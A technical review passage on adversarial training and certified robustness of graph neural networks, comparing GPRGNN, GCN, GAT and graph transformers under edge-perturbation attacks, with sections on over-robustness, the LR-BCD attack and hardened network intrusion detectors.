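Without the nonlinear function σ, the class scores of a two-layer GCN are Â²XW. Training can change only W, which turns words into scores. Â² comes from the graph, including any false edges, so training doesn't change a false neighbour's share of the average. The network can learn to rely on words that are hard to exploit, but it can't learn to give a paper's own words more weight than its neighbours' words.

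GPRGNN separates these two steps. A small network with two layers and 64 hidden units first turns each node's features into class scores H without looking at the edges. GPRGNN then mixes the scores:

Z = softmax(γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H)

Here γ₀ is the weight on a node's own scores, γ₁ the weight on the average over its direct neighbours, and γ₁₀ the weight on an average that reaches ten hops. GPRGNN learns these 11 weights along with the rest of the network. If γ₀ is 1 and the others are zero, it ignores the edges. If only γ₂ is non-zero, it mixes scores like a two-layer GCN. The weights can also be negative, which is useful on heterophilic graphs, where neighbours tend to have different classes. Gosch and colleagues also tested ChebNetII, which learns a similar sum built from Chebyshev polynomials of the adjacency matrix instead of plain powers.

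### A false edge on a small graph

In a small example, three papers are all linked to one another, and each has a score of 1 in favour of its true class. With self-links, every entry of Â is 1/3, so the averages are also 1 at every hop. An attacker then links the first paper to an unrelated one that scores −4 and has no other links. The first paper's own score is still 1, but its one-hop average drops to −0.59 and its two-hop average to −0.18.

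The table gives the first paper's final score for three choices of weights. The last column has no attack, but the paper's own words are misleading and score −0.8, so both averages are 0.4.

| Weights on 0, 1 and 2 hops | No attack | False edge | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (as in a GCN) | 1.00 | −0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.20 |

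Moving half of the weight to the paper's own score is enough to withstand the false edge, but the network then misclassifies the paper with misleading words. The best weights depend on how often edges are misleading compared with words. Adversarial training makes edges misleading more often, and GPRGNN can adjust its weights in response.

### Results on new nodes

Gosch and colleagues used 20 labelled nodes per class for training, another 20 per class for validation, and 10% of all nodes for testing. The remaining nodes stayed in the training graph without labels and received pseudo-labels. The test nodes and their edges joined the graph only after training. They tested each network against an adaptive attack.

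The attacks in the table use LR-BCD with a budget of 25% of the test nodes' edges, and the changes at each node are limited to half the node's degree. On Cora-ML this comes to about 0.7 changes per test node. The adversarially trained networks were trained against the same kind of attack with a 20% budget.

APPNP is a useful control because it has the same structure as GPRGNN but fixed hop weights. In these tests it put 10% of the weight on a node's own scores and 35% on the ten-hop average. The figures are percentage accuracy under attack, averaged over three random splits.

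| Graph | Network | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | GCN | 45.3 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| Citeseer | APPNP | 48.3 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Citeseer | GPRGNN | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| Cora | GCN | 47.9 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| Cora | APPNP | 55.1 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| Cora | GPRGNN | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 48.5 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| Cora-ML | APPNP | 55.5 | 58.6 | 61.4 |
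| Cora-ML | GPRGNN | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| PubMed | GCN | 52.8 | 57.9 | 60.7 |
| PubMed | APPNP | 55.2 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| PubMed | GPRGNN | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 |

Adding adversarial training to self-training improved the GCN and APPNP by one to four points and GPRGNN by two to 13. APPNP's average gain was only slightly larger than the GCN's (2.6 points against 2.3), so the separate feature network and longer reach account for little of GPRGNN's larger gain, and the learned weights probably account for most of it.

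The size of the effect is less certain. On Cora and Citeseer, the extra gain from adversarial training is about as large as the uncertainty from using only three splits, but on PubMed the gain is much larger than the uncertainty. For GPRGNN on Cora and Citeseer, self-training accounts for more of the total gain than adversarial training.

The added robustness did not reduce accuracy on clean data. Adversarially trained GPRGNN classified 73.7% of unattacked nodes correctly on Citeseer and 80.5% on PubMed, compared with 72.0% and 77.4% for an ordinary GCN.

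Results for GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, also support the idea that flexible networks gain more from adversarial training. On Citeseer, its accuracy under the same attack was 29.4% with ordinary training, 38.6% with self-training and 53.7% with self-training and adversarial training combined. Adversarial training added 15 points, more than it added for GPRGNN, though from a much lower starting point. Gosch and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained GAT is no more robust than a GCN. That is true here when the attack has a limit per node, but without this limit their best GAT kept 59.8% accuracy and their best GCN 46.1%.

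Adversarial training does not always help models with learnable message passing. On Cora, ChebNetII reached 59.6% under attack with self-training alone and 57.9% after adversarial training against LR-BCD.

### Comparison with other defences

On Citeseer, the Soft Median defence kept 61.5% accuracy under the same attack, 8.6 points less than adversarially trained GPRGNN. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Soft Median had no pseudo-labels. GPRGNN with self-training but no adversarial training reached 63.7%, and Gosch and colleagues did not test a self-trained version of Soft Median.

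In a separate comparison on Citeseer, GPRGNN scored 64.6% under a 25% LR-BCD attack, ahead of GRAND at 59.7% and Soft Median at 57.1%. The main results rank the three in the same order, but GPRGNN's score there is 5.5 points higher. One set of runs is therefore not enough to establish a difference of a few points between defences.

### Graphs with mixed neighbourhoods

Gosch and colleagues also tested three graphs in which neighbours often belong to different classes. WikiCS consists of Wikipedia articles on computer science. The version of Squirrel used here omits the duplicate nodes found in older versions. The third is a synthetic graph with two classes, where links between classes are about four times as likely as links within them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, again with a 25% budget and a limit per node.

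| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GPRGNN, clean | GPRGNN, attacked | Adversarial GPRGNN, clean | Adversarial GPRGNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 74.6 | 35.4 | 72.8 | 49.7 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 15.8 | 40.0 | 28.4 | 37.8 | 33.8 |
| Synthetic | 62.0 | 45.1 | 86.5 | 59.6 | 85.5 | 67.0 |

On WikiCS, GPRGNN was 14 points more accurate than the GCN under attack even with ordinary training, and adversarial training added another 13. On Squirrel, adversarial training raised accuracy by about five points under attack and lowered it by two on the clean graph. All the networks do poorly on Squirrel, and the results vary so much between splits that the gain may be due to chance.

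The synthetic graph gives some evidence about adversarial training without self-training, because Gosch and colleagues divided its known nodes between training and validation, leaving no unlabelled nodes to self-train on. Accuracy under attack still rose by 7.4 points.

### Certified accuracy

All these figures depend on how strong the attack is, so Gosch and colleagues also computed certified accuracy. This is the share of nodes that a network classifies correctly and whose predictions provably cannot change under any attack within a given budget.

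They used randomised smoothing, which makes 100,000 random copies of the graph. It deletes each existing edge from a copy with 60% probability and adds each missing edge with 1% probability. The network classifies a node in all the copies, and the most common class becomes the prediction. An attacker who changes one edge makes some copies more likely and others less likely, but only by a known factor, which limits how much the attacker can shift the vote.

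If an attacker adds one edge, that edge is missing from 99% of the copies of the clean graph and 60% of the copies of the attacked graph. In the worst case, all votes for the true class come from copies without the edge, and the class keeps at least 0.60/0.99, or about 61%, of its original share. If it had 90% of the votes, it keeps at least 54.5%, which is still a majority, so no single added edge anywhere in the graph can change the prediction. If it had 80%, the guarantee is only 48.5%, so the method can't certify the node, even though it may be robust. To certify a node against three added edges, the true class needs about 99% of the votes.

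The vote shares are estimates from random samples, and Gosch and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of error. The table gives certified accuracy as a percentage. Adversarial training used LR-BCD as the attack.

| Network | Citeseer, no change | Citeseer, 3 added | Citeseer, 5 deleted | Cora, no change | Cora, 3 added | Cora, 5 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 30.9 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
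| Adversarial GCN | 35.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GPRGNN | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 37.7 | 40.9 |
| Soft Median | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 66.9 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| Adversarial GPRGNN | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 74.7 | 67.5 | 69.3 |

Adversarially trained GPRGNN had the best result in every column. Its certified accuracy with three added edges was 25 to 30 points higher than ordinary GPRGNN's. Adversarial training did little to improve the GCN.

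But on a graph the size of Cora, each random copy gains about 37,000 random edges and keeps only about 2,200 real ones. This noise is why the GCN classifies only 31% of Cora's nodes correctly even without an attack. A network that ignored edges would be unaffected by the noise, and its predictions would be certified against any number of edge changes. A network can therefore raise its certified accuracy by using the graph less. GPRGNN's 67.5% on Cora is well above the 55% that Kipf and Welling got from words alone, but the pseudo-labels could explain the difference even if GPRGNN hardly used the edges.

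The guarantee also covers only the vote over random copies, not a single run of the network, and it holds for only a handful of changes at a time.

### Graph subspace energy

LR-BCD and PR-BCD perturb individual edges. Another approach perturbs the large-scale patterns described by the adjacency matrix's eigenvectors and singular vectors. An early example is Li and colleagues' spectral adversarial training (2022), which, according to Mafi and colleagues, uses gradients to perturb the eigenvectors. The tests of this method were transductive, so memorisation may have inflated the results.

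Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, perturbed the singular values instead and tested on unseen nodes. An adjacency matrix with n rows has n singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ, each measuring the strength of one pattern. The graph subspace energy is the sum over a chosen range of them:

GSE(A) = Σ σᵢ, for i from β₁n to β₂n

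where β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1. Over the full range, this is the ordinary energy of the graph.

A graph of four nodes joined by two separate edges has four singular values of 1, so its energy is 4. Adding a third edge that joins the pairs into a chain changes the values to 1.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.62, and the energy rises to 4.47. Adding a fourth edge that closes the chain into a ring changes them to 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the energy falls back to 4. However, the sum of the two largest values rises with each added edge, from 2 to 3.24 to 4. Whether an added edge raises the energy can therefore depend on the range of singular values included in the sum.

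Liu and colleagues found that, with a suitable range, the energy rose as Metattack changed more edges on Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and as LR-BCD did so on Cora and Citeseer. They treated the energy as an indicator of attack strength. But the squares of all the singular values add up to twice the number of edges, so adding harmless edges also increases that total. Part of the rise may therefore reflect the number of added edges.

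Liu and colleagues put the energy into the inner maximisation of adversarial training:

max over A′ of [loss on A′ + λ · GSE(A′)]

where λ sets the weight of the energy. In each step, the algorithm follows the gradient to raise the loss and then breaks the resulting matrix down into its singular values. It leaves the largest values alone, adds a constant α to those in the chosen range, drops the rest and rebuilds the matrix. They suggest keeping α below about √(Δ/n), where Δ is the number of matrix entries the attacker may change. For 271 changes on Cora's 2,708 nodes, that is 0.32. The published algorithm includes no step that turns the rebuilt matrix back into whole edges, so, like GraphDefense, it appears to train on graphs that no attacker could produce.

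Computing all the singular values is slow, taking 3.9 seconds per pass on a random graph with 1,000 nodes. A version that first compresses the matrix by random projection took 0.1 seconds, and one based on the Nyström method, which reconstructs the matrix from a sample of its columns, took 0.05 seconds. On PubMed, the full version ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics card, but the Nyström version ran.

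The table gives GPRGNN's accuracy in per cent under attacks with a 25% budget.

| Graph and attack | Ordinary | Trained with LR-BCD | Trained with energy | Energy, Nyström version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, LR-BCD | 65.9 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Cora, PR-BCD | 65.6 | 67.6 | 72.5 | 76.3 |
| Citeseer, LR-BCD | 58.1 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 68.6 |
| Citeseer, PR-BCD | 61.2 | 62.9 | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| PubMed, LR-BCD | 63.6 | 69.3 | – | 69.3 |
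| PubMed, PR-BCD | 64.7 | 62.5 | – | 66.3 |
| WikiCS, LR-BCD | 53.1 | 61.9 | – | 61.5 |
| WikiCS, PR-BCD | 53.1 | 63.4 | – | 61.5 |

On Cora and Citeseer, the energy methods did three to ten points better than training with LR-BCD. On the two larger graphs they had little or no advantage.

Liu and colleagues' lead on the small graphs is also doubtful, because the older method, GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD, did better in Gosch and colleagues' own tests. Under a 25% LR-BCD attack, it scored 70.1% on Citeseer and 74.7% on PubMed in those tests, but 65.4% and 69.3% in Liu and colleagues' rerun, where their new methods reached 70.3% and 69.3%. The rerun doesn't seem to have been a harder test, since an undefended GCN scored eight or nine points higher in it on these two graphs.

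Liu and colleagues also report that energy training raises accuracy on clean graphs. On Citeseer, GPRGNN reached 76.5% accuracy with energy training. They list ordinary GPRGNN's accuracy on the same graph as 74.4% in one comparison and 63.6% in another, so the improvement is either about 2 points or about 13.

It isn't clear that the energy explains the robustness. In a simpler version, the algorithm draws random perturbed graphs within the budget and trains on the one with the highest energy, without using the loss. This version scored 73.3% on Cora under LR-BCD, almost the same as the full method, and 71.6% on Citeseer under PR-BCD, better than the full method. The Nyström version scales up an approximation of the whole matrix instead of raising a middle range of singular values, and it works about as well. Training on varied, unusual graphs may matter more than which singular values the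 algorithm changes.

One of their experiments helps to settle whether adversarial training works on the citation graphs without self-training, a question Gosch and colleagues left open. On Citeseer without pseudo-labels, training with LR-BCD raised GPRGNN's accuracy under a 25% LR-BCD attack from 45.1% to 53.8%, and energy training raised it to 67.9%. Ordinary GPRGNN was unusually weak in this test, with 59.6% accuracy on the clean graph, so the gains may be smaller for a better-tuned network.

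### What theory guarantees for unseen graphs

Experiments on unseen nodes measure robustness on particular datasets, while a generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. In *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, Sun and Lin (2024) proved such bounds for GCNs and other message-passing networks under attack. In *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tightened these bounds.

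Both results use the PAC-Bayesian approach, which asks how much random noise one can add to the weights before the predictions change. A network that tolerates a lot of noise does not depend on finely tuned weights and is less likely to have overfitted. For a GCN with l layers and K classes, trained on N graphs, Liang and colleagues' bound has the form

error under attack on new graphs ≤ (share of training graphs with a margin of at most g under attack) + C

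where the margin is the lead of the true class over the strongest rival, and C is of the order of

√[ (l² K (B + ε)² S + ln(Nl/δ)) / (g² N) ]

B is the length of the longest node feature vector, ε is the most the attacker can change such a vector, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. S measures the size of the weights and grows with the product of the squared factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. Halving C takes roughly four times as many training graphs or twice the margin.

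Unlike LAT-GCN's penalty, the bound accounts for rescaling of the weights. Doubling both weight matrices of a two-layer network multiplies S by 16 and its contribution to C by 4. The margins also grow fourfold, so one can use a larger g, and the two effects cancel.

The older bound has the factor h ln(lh) in place of K, where h is the largest number of hidden units in a layer. With two layers, 64 hidden units and seven classes, this factor is about 310 instead of 7. Ignoring constants, using K makes the main term about 6.7 times smaller.

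The result covers the classification of whole graphs drawn independently of one another, such as molecules, so it is of little use for node classification on a single graph like Cora. C is also the same whether the attacker may change one edge or all of them, because Liang and colleagues let the attacker replace the adjacency matrix with any other, and use only the fact that multiplying a vector by the normalised matrix never makes it longer. They acknowledge this limitation. The first term of the bound requires the worst possible attack on each training graph, but a gradient attack such as PR-BCD may find only a weaker one. The bound may therefore not hold if its first term is measured with PR-BCD, even when the network looks robust to that attack on its training graphs.

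### Graph transformers

Graph transformers are more flexible than GPRGNN. In most of them, every node can use information from every other node, and the network learns how much weight to give each. They take the edges into account mainly through positional encodings, extra inputs that describe a node's place in the graph, such as its distance from other nodes.

This makes gradient attacks, and so adversarial training, harder to apply. For example, the transformer Graphormer learns a separate number for each distance between two nodes. It has one for a distance of two and another for three, but none for 2.5, so an attacker has no gradient for estimating the effect of a slightly stronger edge. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) solved this by building a smooth version of each network for the attack. The smooth version must give the same predictions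 as the original on any real graph, change continuously between graphs, and not take much more time or memory.

For Graphormer, Foth and colleagues interpolate between the learned values. A node with a fractional degree of 3.2 gets 80% of the vector for degree three and 20% of that for degree four. For distances, an edge of strength 0.1 counts as ten steps, so a weak edge hardly shortens any path. Other transformers use the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. The gradients of these eigenvectors are often unstable, so Foth and colleagues replace them with a simpler approximation.

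They attacked five transformers on graphs that were not used in training. One task was to detect fake news from trees of retweets. The attacker could not alter the original retweets but could attach users from other trees, which corresponds to getting existing accounts to share a story. Changing 2% of the edges could halve a transformer's accuracy. A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. On synthetic graphs with six clusters, however, the transformers withstood small attacks better than the message-passing networks.

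Foth and colleagues then used their attacks for adversarial training and report that it substantially improved robustness. They also report that transformers, because they are flexible, can learn robust predictions significantly better than ordinary message-passing networks. This fits the results for GPRGNN and GAT, which also gained more than a GCN did. But most graph transformers compare every pair of nodes, so their time and memory grow with the square of the number of nodes. Foth and colleagues therefore tested them on collections of small graphs rather than on a graph as large as ogbn-arxiv.

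## Which changes the defence should be trained to withstand

Adversarial training changes the graph but keeps the labels. If the attack adds three false links from a paper on neural networks to papers on genetic algorithms, the loss is still computed with "neural networks" as the correct label. But edges are part of the evidence about a node's class, and enough changed edges can make another class more likely than the original one. Training the network to keep its prediction in such cases teaches it to ignore evidence it should use.

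### Synthetic graphs with a known right answer

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied this problem on synthetic graphs, where they could calculate the most likely class of every node. Each training graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes share an edge with a probability of 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't. A node therefore has about 3.2 neighbours from its own class and 0.7 from the other, as in Cora. Each node also has 21 features, drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the class. The distance K between the two centres, in standard deviations, determines how much the features reveal about the class.

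Bayes' rule then gives the best possible prediction. An edge to a class A node is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely for a node in class A as for one in class B, so each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by about 4.2. For a node with three neighbours in A, one in B, and features that favour neither class, the odds are 4.2², or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. Two added edges to B nodes make the odds even. A third makes B about four times as likely as A, so a network that still predicts A is predicting the less likely class.

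Deleting an edge to a node in class A shifts the odds by the same factor as adding an edge to a node in class B. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues proved that these two kinds of change alter a node's most likely class with the fewest edits on such graphs.

### Over-robustness

Their definition compares the network f with a reference classifier g, which here is Bayes' rule. Let G be the clean graph and G′ a perturbed graph within the attacker's budget. G′ is an over-robust example for a node if three conditions hold for that node:

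- f(G) = g(G), so the network is right on the clean graph
- g(G′) ≠ g(G), so the change alters the most likely class
- f(G′) = f(G), so the network keeps its old answer

An adversarial example is the opposite case, where g keeps its answer and f changes.

To see how often ordinary budgets allow such changes, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues linked each test node to nodes of the other class. The last four columns of the table give the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed. Nettack's tests use budgets of up to the node's degree plus two.

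| K | Best accuracy from features alone (%) | Best accuracy with edges (%) | 1 edge added | 3 edges | As many as the degree | Degree plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 76.5 | 93.1 | 6.8 | 38.2 | 49.1 | 92.9 |
| 3.0 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The more the edges matter for classification, the fewer changes it takes to alter the right answer. With K = 1.5, adding three edges changes the right answer for 38% of nodes, so a network that withstood every three-edge attack would misclassify those nodes after the edges were added.

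Over-robustness is calculated from two averages. The first is the number of changes a network withstands at each node, divided by the node's degree and averaged over nodes. The second is calculated the same way, except that the count at each node stops when the node's most likely class changes. Over-robustness is the share of the first average that the second leaves out. For example, if a network withstands four changes at a node and only the first three preserve the node's class, a quarter of its measured robustness there is over-robustness.

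The table gives results for K = 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree. The weak attack adds edges from the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Over-robustness, weak attack (%) | Over-robustness, Nettack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 57.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 |
| GCN | 71.5 | 30.3 | 11.4 |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1 | 20.9 | 3.6 |
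| Label propagation alone | 89.2 | 13.7 | 5.4 |

When a GCN predicts a node's class, it uses the features of the node's neighbours but not their known classes. A class B neighbour whose features resemble those of class A therefore hardly affects the average of those features, although its label is strong evidence that the node belongs to B. Label propagation does use the known classes, which explains why adding it to the GCN improved accuracy and reduced over-robustness. Over-robustness is lower under Nettack because Nettack often changes a GCN's prediction before the node's most likely class has changed.

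Edge attacks cannot affect the features-only network, so a conventional robustness test would rank it first, even though it has the lowest accuracy and the highest over-robustness in the table.

On real graphs, nobody knows the reference classifier. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues found that, among Cora-ML nodes with one edge, the median node kept its GCN prediction after gaining more than ten edges to nodes of a single other class. They suspect that the most stable predictions are over-robust, but can't confirm it.

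Limits on graph-wide statistics don't solve the problem. Nettack's rule about node degrees, for example, allows an attacker to take an edge between two class A nodes and another between two class B nodes and swap their endpoints. Every node keeps its degree, but each edge now joins a class A node to a class B node. On synthetic graphs with a realistic degree distribution, applying the rule barely changed the measured over-robustness.

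They also proved that robustness need not reduce accuracy when a network classifies one new node. If the reference is the best possible classifier, a network that always agrees with it has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. But this requires a network flexible enough to match the reference, which a GCN that ignores known labels may not be. The theorem suggests that when adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, as it did with Xu and colleagues' 20% budget, the changes used in training may have been too large.

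### What a 5% budget allows on Cora-ML

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks, but Gosch and colleagues did in their study of unseen nodes. They argued that the attacks used in earlier adversarial training were far too permissive. In Cora-ML, for example, most nodes have fewer than three edges, yet by their count a 5% budget allows 798 changes.

That figure counts each edge twice. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* lists Cora-ML with 2,810 nodes, 15,962 edges and an average degree of 5.68. Each edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the graph has about 7,981 edges (2,810 × 5.68 / 2), and 5% of that is 399. The error doesn't affect the experiments of Gosch and colleagues, because their budget formula halves the sum of the degrees.

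Even with 399 changes, an attacker can make false edges outnumber real ones at many nodes. A node with two edges requires three false ones, so the budget covers 133 such nodes, or up to 266 if every false edge joins two targets. Gosch and colleagues saw this pattern when they attacked a self-trained GCN on Cora-ML using PR-BCD, which limits only the total number of changes. Many of the misclassified nodes had received more false edges than they had real ones.

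### How LR-BCD limits the changes at each node

To prevent this, they designed LR-BCD (locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent), which adds a limit on the number of edge changes at each node to PR-BCD's search. The limit is usually half the node's degree, rounded down, but a quarter of the degree on ogbn-arxiv.

PR-BCD's projection moves the values to the nearest point within the global budget. With thousands of local limits as well, finding the nearest point becomes a hard problem. LR-BCD instead treats the projection as a knapsack problem, which means packing the most valuable items into a bag that can hold only a certain weight. Each candidate flip k has a value sₖ, its score after the gradient step, and a weight wₖ, the same score clipped to between 0 and 1. The algorithm looks for shares cₖ between 0 and 1 that

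maximise Σ cₖsₖ, subject to Σ cₖwₖ ≤ Δ over all flips, and Σ cₖwₖ ≤ Δᵢ over the flips at each node i

where Δ is the global budget and Δᵢ is the limit at node i. Each flip uses up three budgets at once: the global one and those of the two nodes it joins or separates.

LR-BCD solves this approximately with a greedy method:

1. Sort the candidates by value, highest first.
2. Find the smallest of the three remaining budgets for the next candidate.
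3. If the candidate's weight fits, keep it and subtract the weight from all three budgets. Otherwise set it to zero.
4. Continue until the candidates or the global budget run out.

After the last gradient step, the algorithm runs the same procedure with every weight set to 1, which produces whole edge flips.

Suppose the global budget is three flips, and papers P, Q, R and T have 2, 5, 3 and 6 edges. Their limits are 1, 2, 1 and 3. The attack considers five new edges:

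| Candidate edge | Value | Weight | Smallest remaining budget | Kept during the search? | Final flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P–Q | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 (P) | Yes | Yes |
| P–T | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (P) | No | No |
| R–T | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 (R) | Yes | Yes |
| Q–R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 (R) | No | No |
| Q–T | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 (Q) | Yes | Yes |

Flipping P–Q uses up P's limit, so the attack can't also flip P–T, despite its high value. Without local limits, the attack would make the three most valuable flips, P–Q, P–T and R–T, and P would have as many false edges as real ones.

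The greedy method can miss the best combination, because choosing one valuable edge may rule out two others that are worth more together. Gosch and colleagues found that LR-BCD was about as strong as PR-BCD on Cora-ML when they removed the local limits, but this doesn't test how well the greedy choice works when the limits apply. Sorting the block takes little time, and memory use remains proportional to the block size.

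Limiting changes to half a node's degree is convenient, but it doesn't guarantee that the node keeps its class. On the synthetic graphs with K = 1.5, adding a single edge changed the most likely class of 7% of nodes. Gosch and colleagues say that there is no clear way to choose the best limit and that experts in each application have to set it.

### What the budget does to the trained network

GPRGNN's learned weights show how a network responds to its training budget. If two linked papers score 3 and 1 for a topic, a low-pass filter keeps their average, 2, and a high-pass filter keeps each score's difference from that average, +1 and −1. Low-pass filters suit homophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to be similar.

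GPRGNN learned a low-pass filter on Citeseer, Cora and Cora-ML with ordinary training, but a high-pass filter on all three after adversarial training with PR-BCD. The network then put most of its weight on a node's own scores and the two-hop average, some on the four-hop average, and almost none on odd numbers of hops. Gosch and colleagues explain this by noting that a node's own information returns to it after two hops, out to a neighbour and back. Other researchers had found similar weights on graphs whose edges carry no information. On Karate Club, a small social network, GPRGNN trained without local limits almost ignored the graph.

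Training with LR-BCD kept the filter broadly low-pass, and the network continued to use the graph. This is the best evidence that the changes chosen for training determine whether a network learns to use edges carefully or to ignore them.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Gosch and colleagues state that a network trained with LR-BCD resists LR-BCD better than one trained with PR-BCD, and that the network trained with PR-BCD is better at resisting PR-BCD. The table gives GPRGNN's accuracy in per cent under attacks with a 25% budget.

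| Graph | LR-BCD training, LR-BCD attack | PR-BCD training, LR-BCD attack | LR-BCD training, PR-BCD attack | PR-BCD training, PR-BCD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 70.1 | 68.5 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Cora | 70.0 | 72.1 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| Cora-ML | 74.4 | 76.7 | 60.8 | 69.0 |
| PubMed | 74.7 | 76.3 | 59.9 | 68.8 |

The statement is true only on Citeseer. On the other three graphs, training without local limits gave higher accuracy under both attacks, although the differences under LR-BCD are small compared with the variation between data splits.

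This doesn't make PR-BCD the better training attack, because the test rewards over-robustness. It compares every prediction with the node's original label, even if the attack has replaced most of the node's neighbours, so a network that hardly uses edges does well, particularly after self-training. Clean accuracy on all four graphs was also slightly lower after PR-BCD training, by 0.1 to 2.6 points.

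On ogbn-arxiv, where there was no self-training, training with local limits gave better results. Under a 10% PR-BCD attack, GPRGNN's accuracy was 50.3% after ordinary training, 48.4% after LR-BCD training and 44.4% after PR-BCD training, the last two with a 5% training budget. Training without local limits therefore made the network less robust even to the kind of attack it had trained on. Under a 10% LR-BCD attack, the accuracies were 52.3%, 53.5% and 52.7% respectively.

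### Intrusion detection, where the possible changes are known

In computer security, the setting determines much of what an attacker can change. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find malicious traffic on an organisation's network. Each node in the graph is an endpoint (an address and port), and each edge is a flow, a record of one communication between two endpoints. A flow has more than 30 features, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. The detectors use E-GraphSAGE, which adapts GraphSAGE to classify edges as benign or malicious.

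Galli and colleagues took their data from two public collections, CTU-13 for botnet traffic and TON-IoT for attacks on connected devices. They trained a separate detector for each of 13 threats, with ten benign flows for every malicious one. The training graph for the Menti botnet has 29,327 nodes and 49,720 flows, and the one for the Neris botnet has 1.4 million flows.

The attacker controls a compromised machine inside the network but can't see the detector's predictions, change the recorded features or delete flows. The attacker can only add to the graph, in three ways:

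| Attack | What the attacker adds | Amounts tested | Effect on undefended detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign flows | Harmless communications from compromised machines to random ones | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | The most damaging in nearly all cases |
| Malicious flows | Malicious communications from compromised machines to random ones | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | Detection falls, then often recovers |
| New nodes | New endpoints that send benign flows | 1, 5, 10, 100, 1,000 | Noticeable only with more than 100 |

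None of these additions makes an existing malicious flow harmless. A botnet's commands are still malicious however much ordinary traffic the same machine sends. The correct label for those flows therefore stays the same at every attack size, whereas replacing enough of a paper's citations can change its correct label.

*Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) introduced these attacks. In its experiments, E-GraphSAGE detected almost no malicious flows in most cases when the attack added the largest number of them. For some threats, however, adding so many malicious flows created a pattern that the detectors recognised. Detection of denial-of-service attacks stayed almost stable, possibly because denial-of-service normally involves many malicious flows from the same machines.

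### How the hardened detectors are trained

Galli and colleagues train each detector for 100 epochs on the clean graph, then for another 100 on a graph with added fake flows. To make a fake flow, they copy a random benign one, keep its features and benign label, and replace both endpoints with nodes that have very few connections. They chose such nodes because attackers can exploit them more easily. The intensity, which sets the number of fake flows, starts at 1 and rises by 1 every 20 epochs to a maximum of 5. The paper's formula doesn't make clear what share of the benign flows an intensity of 1 represents.

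The method that Galli and colleagues call adversarial training adds the kind of edges an attacker could plausibly create, but it doesn't search for changes that raise the detector's loss. In that respect, it is closer to the random edge dropping that Dai and colleagues tried in 2018.

Hardening had little effect on clean data. The average detection rate rose from 94.0% to 95.3% on CTU-13 and from 99.2% to 99.7% on TON-IoT. On CTU-13, the share of alarms that were false rose from 2.0% to 2.6%.

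Under attack, the hardened detectors did better for most threats, with the clearest gains for the Rbot, Menti and Murlo botnets, denial-of-service attacks and password attacks. These results appear only as plots, except for Menti under added benign flows, where the average detection rate rose from 2.7% to 92.6%.

The Menti averages also limit what the rates at individual attack sizes could have been. The undefended detector found every malicious Menti flow on the clean graph, so its 2.7% average can't include the unattacked case. If this is a simple average over the five attack sizes, the five rates add up to 13.5%, so adding even one flow must have cut detection from 100% to 13.5% or less. By the same reasoning, the hardened detector's rate was at least 63% at every size, including 20 flows.

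### Weak training changes and stronger attacks

Galli and colleagues conclude that training with mild changes protects against more severe attacks. On Cora, however, Xu and colleagues found that a network trained with a 5% budget lost almost all its advantage under a 10% attack.

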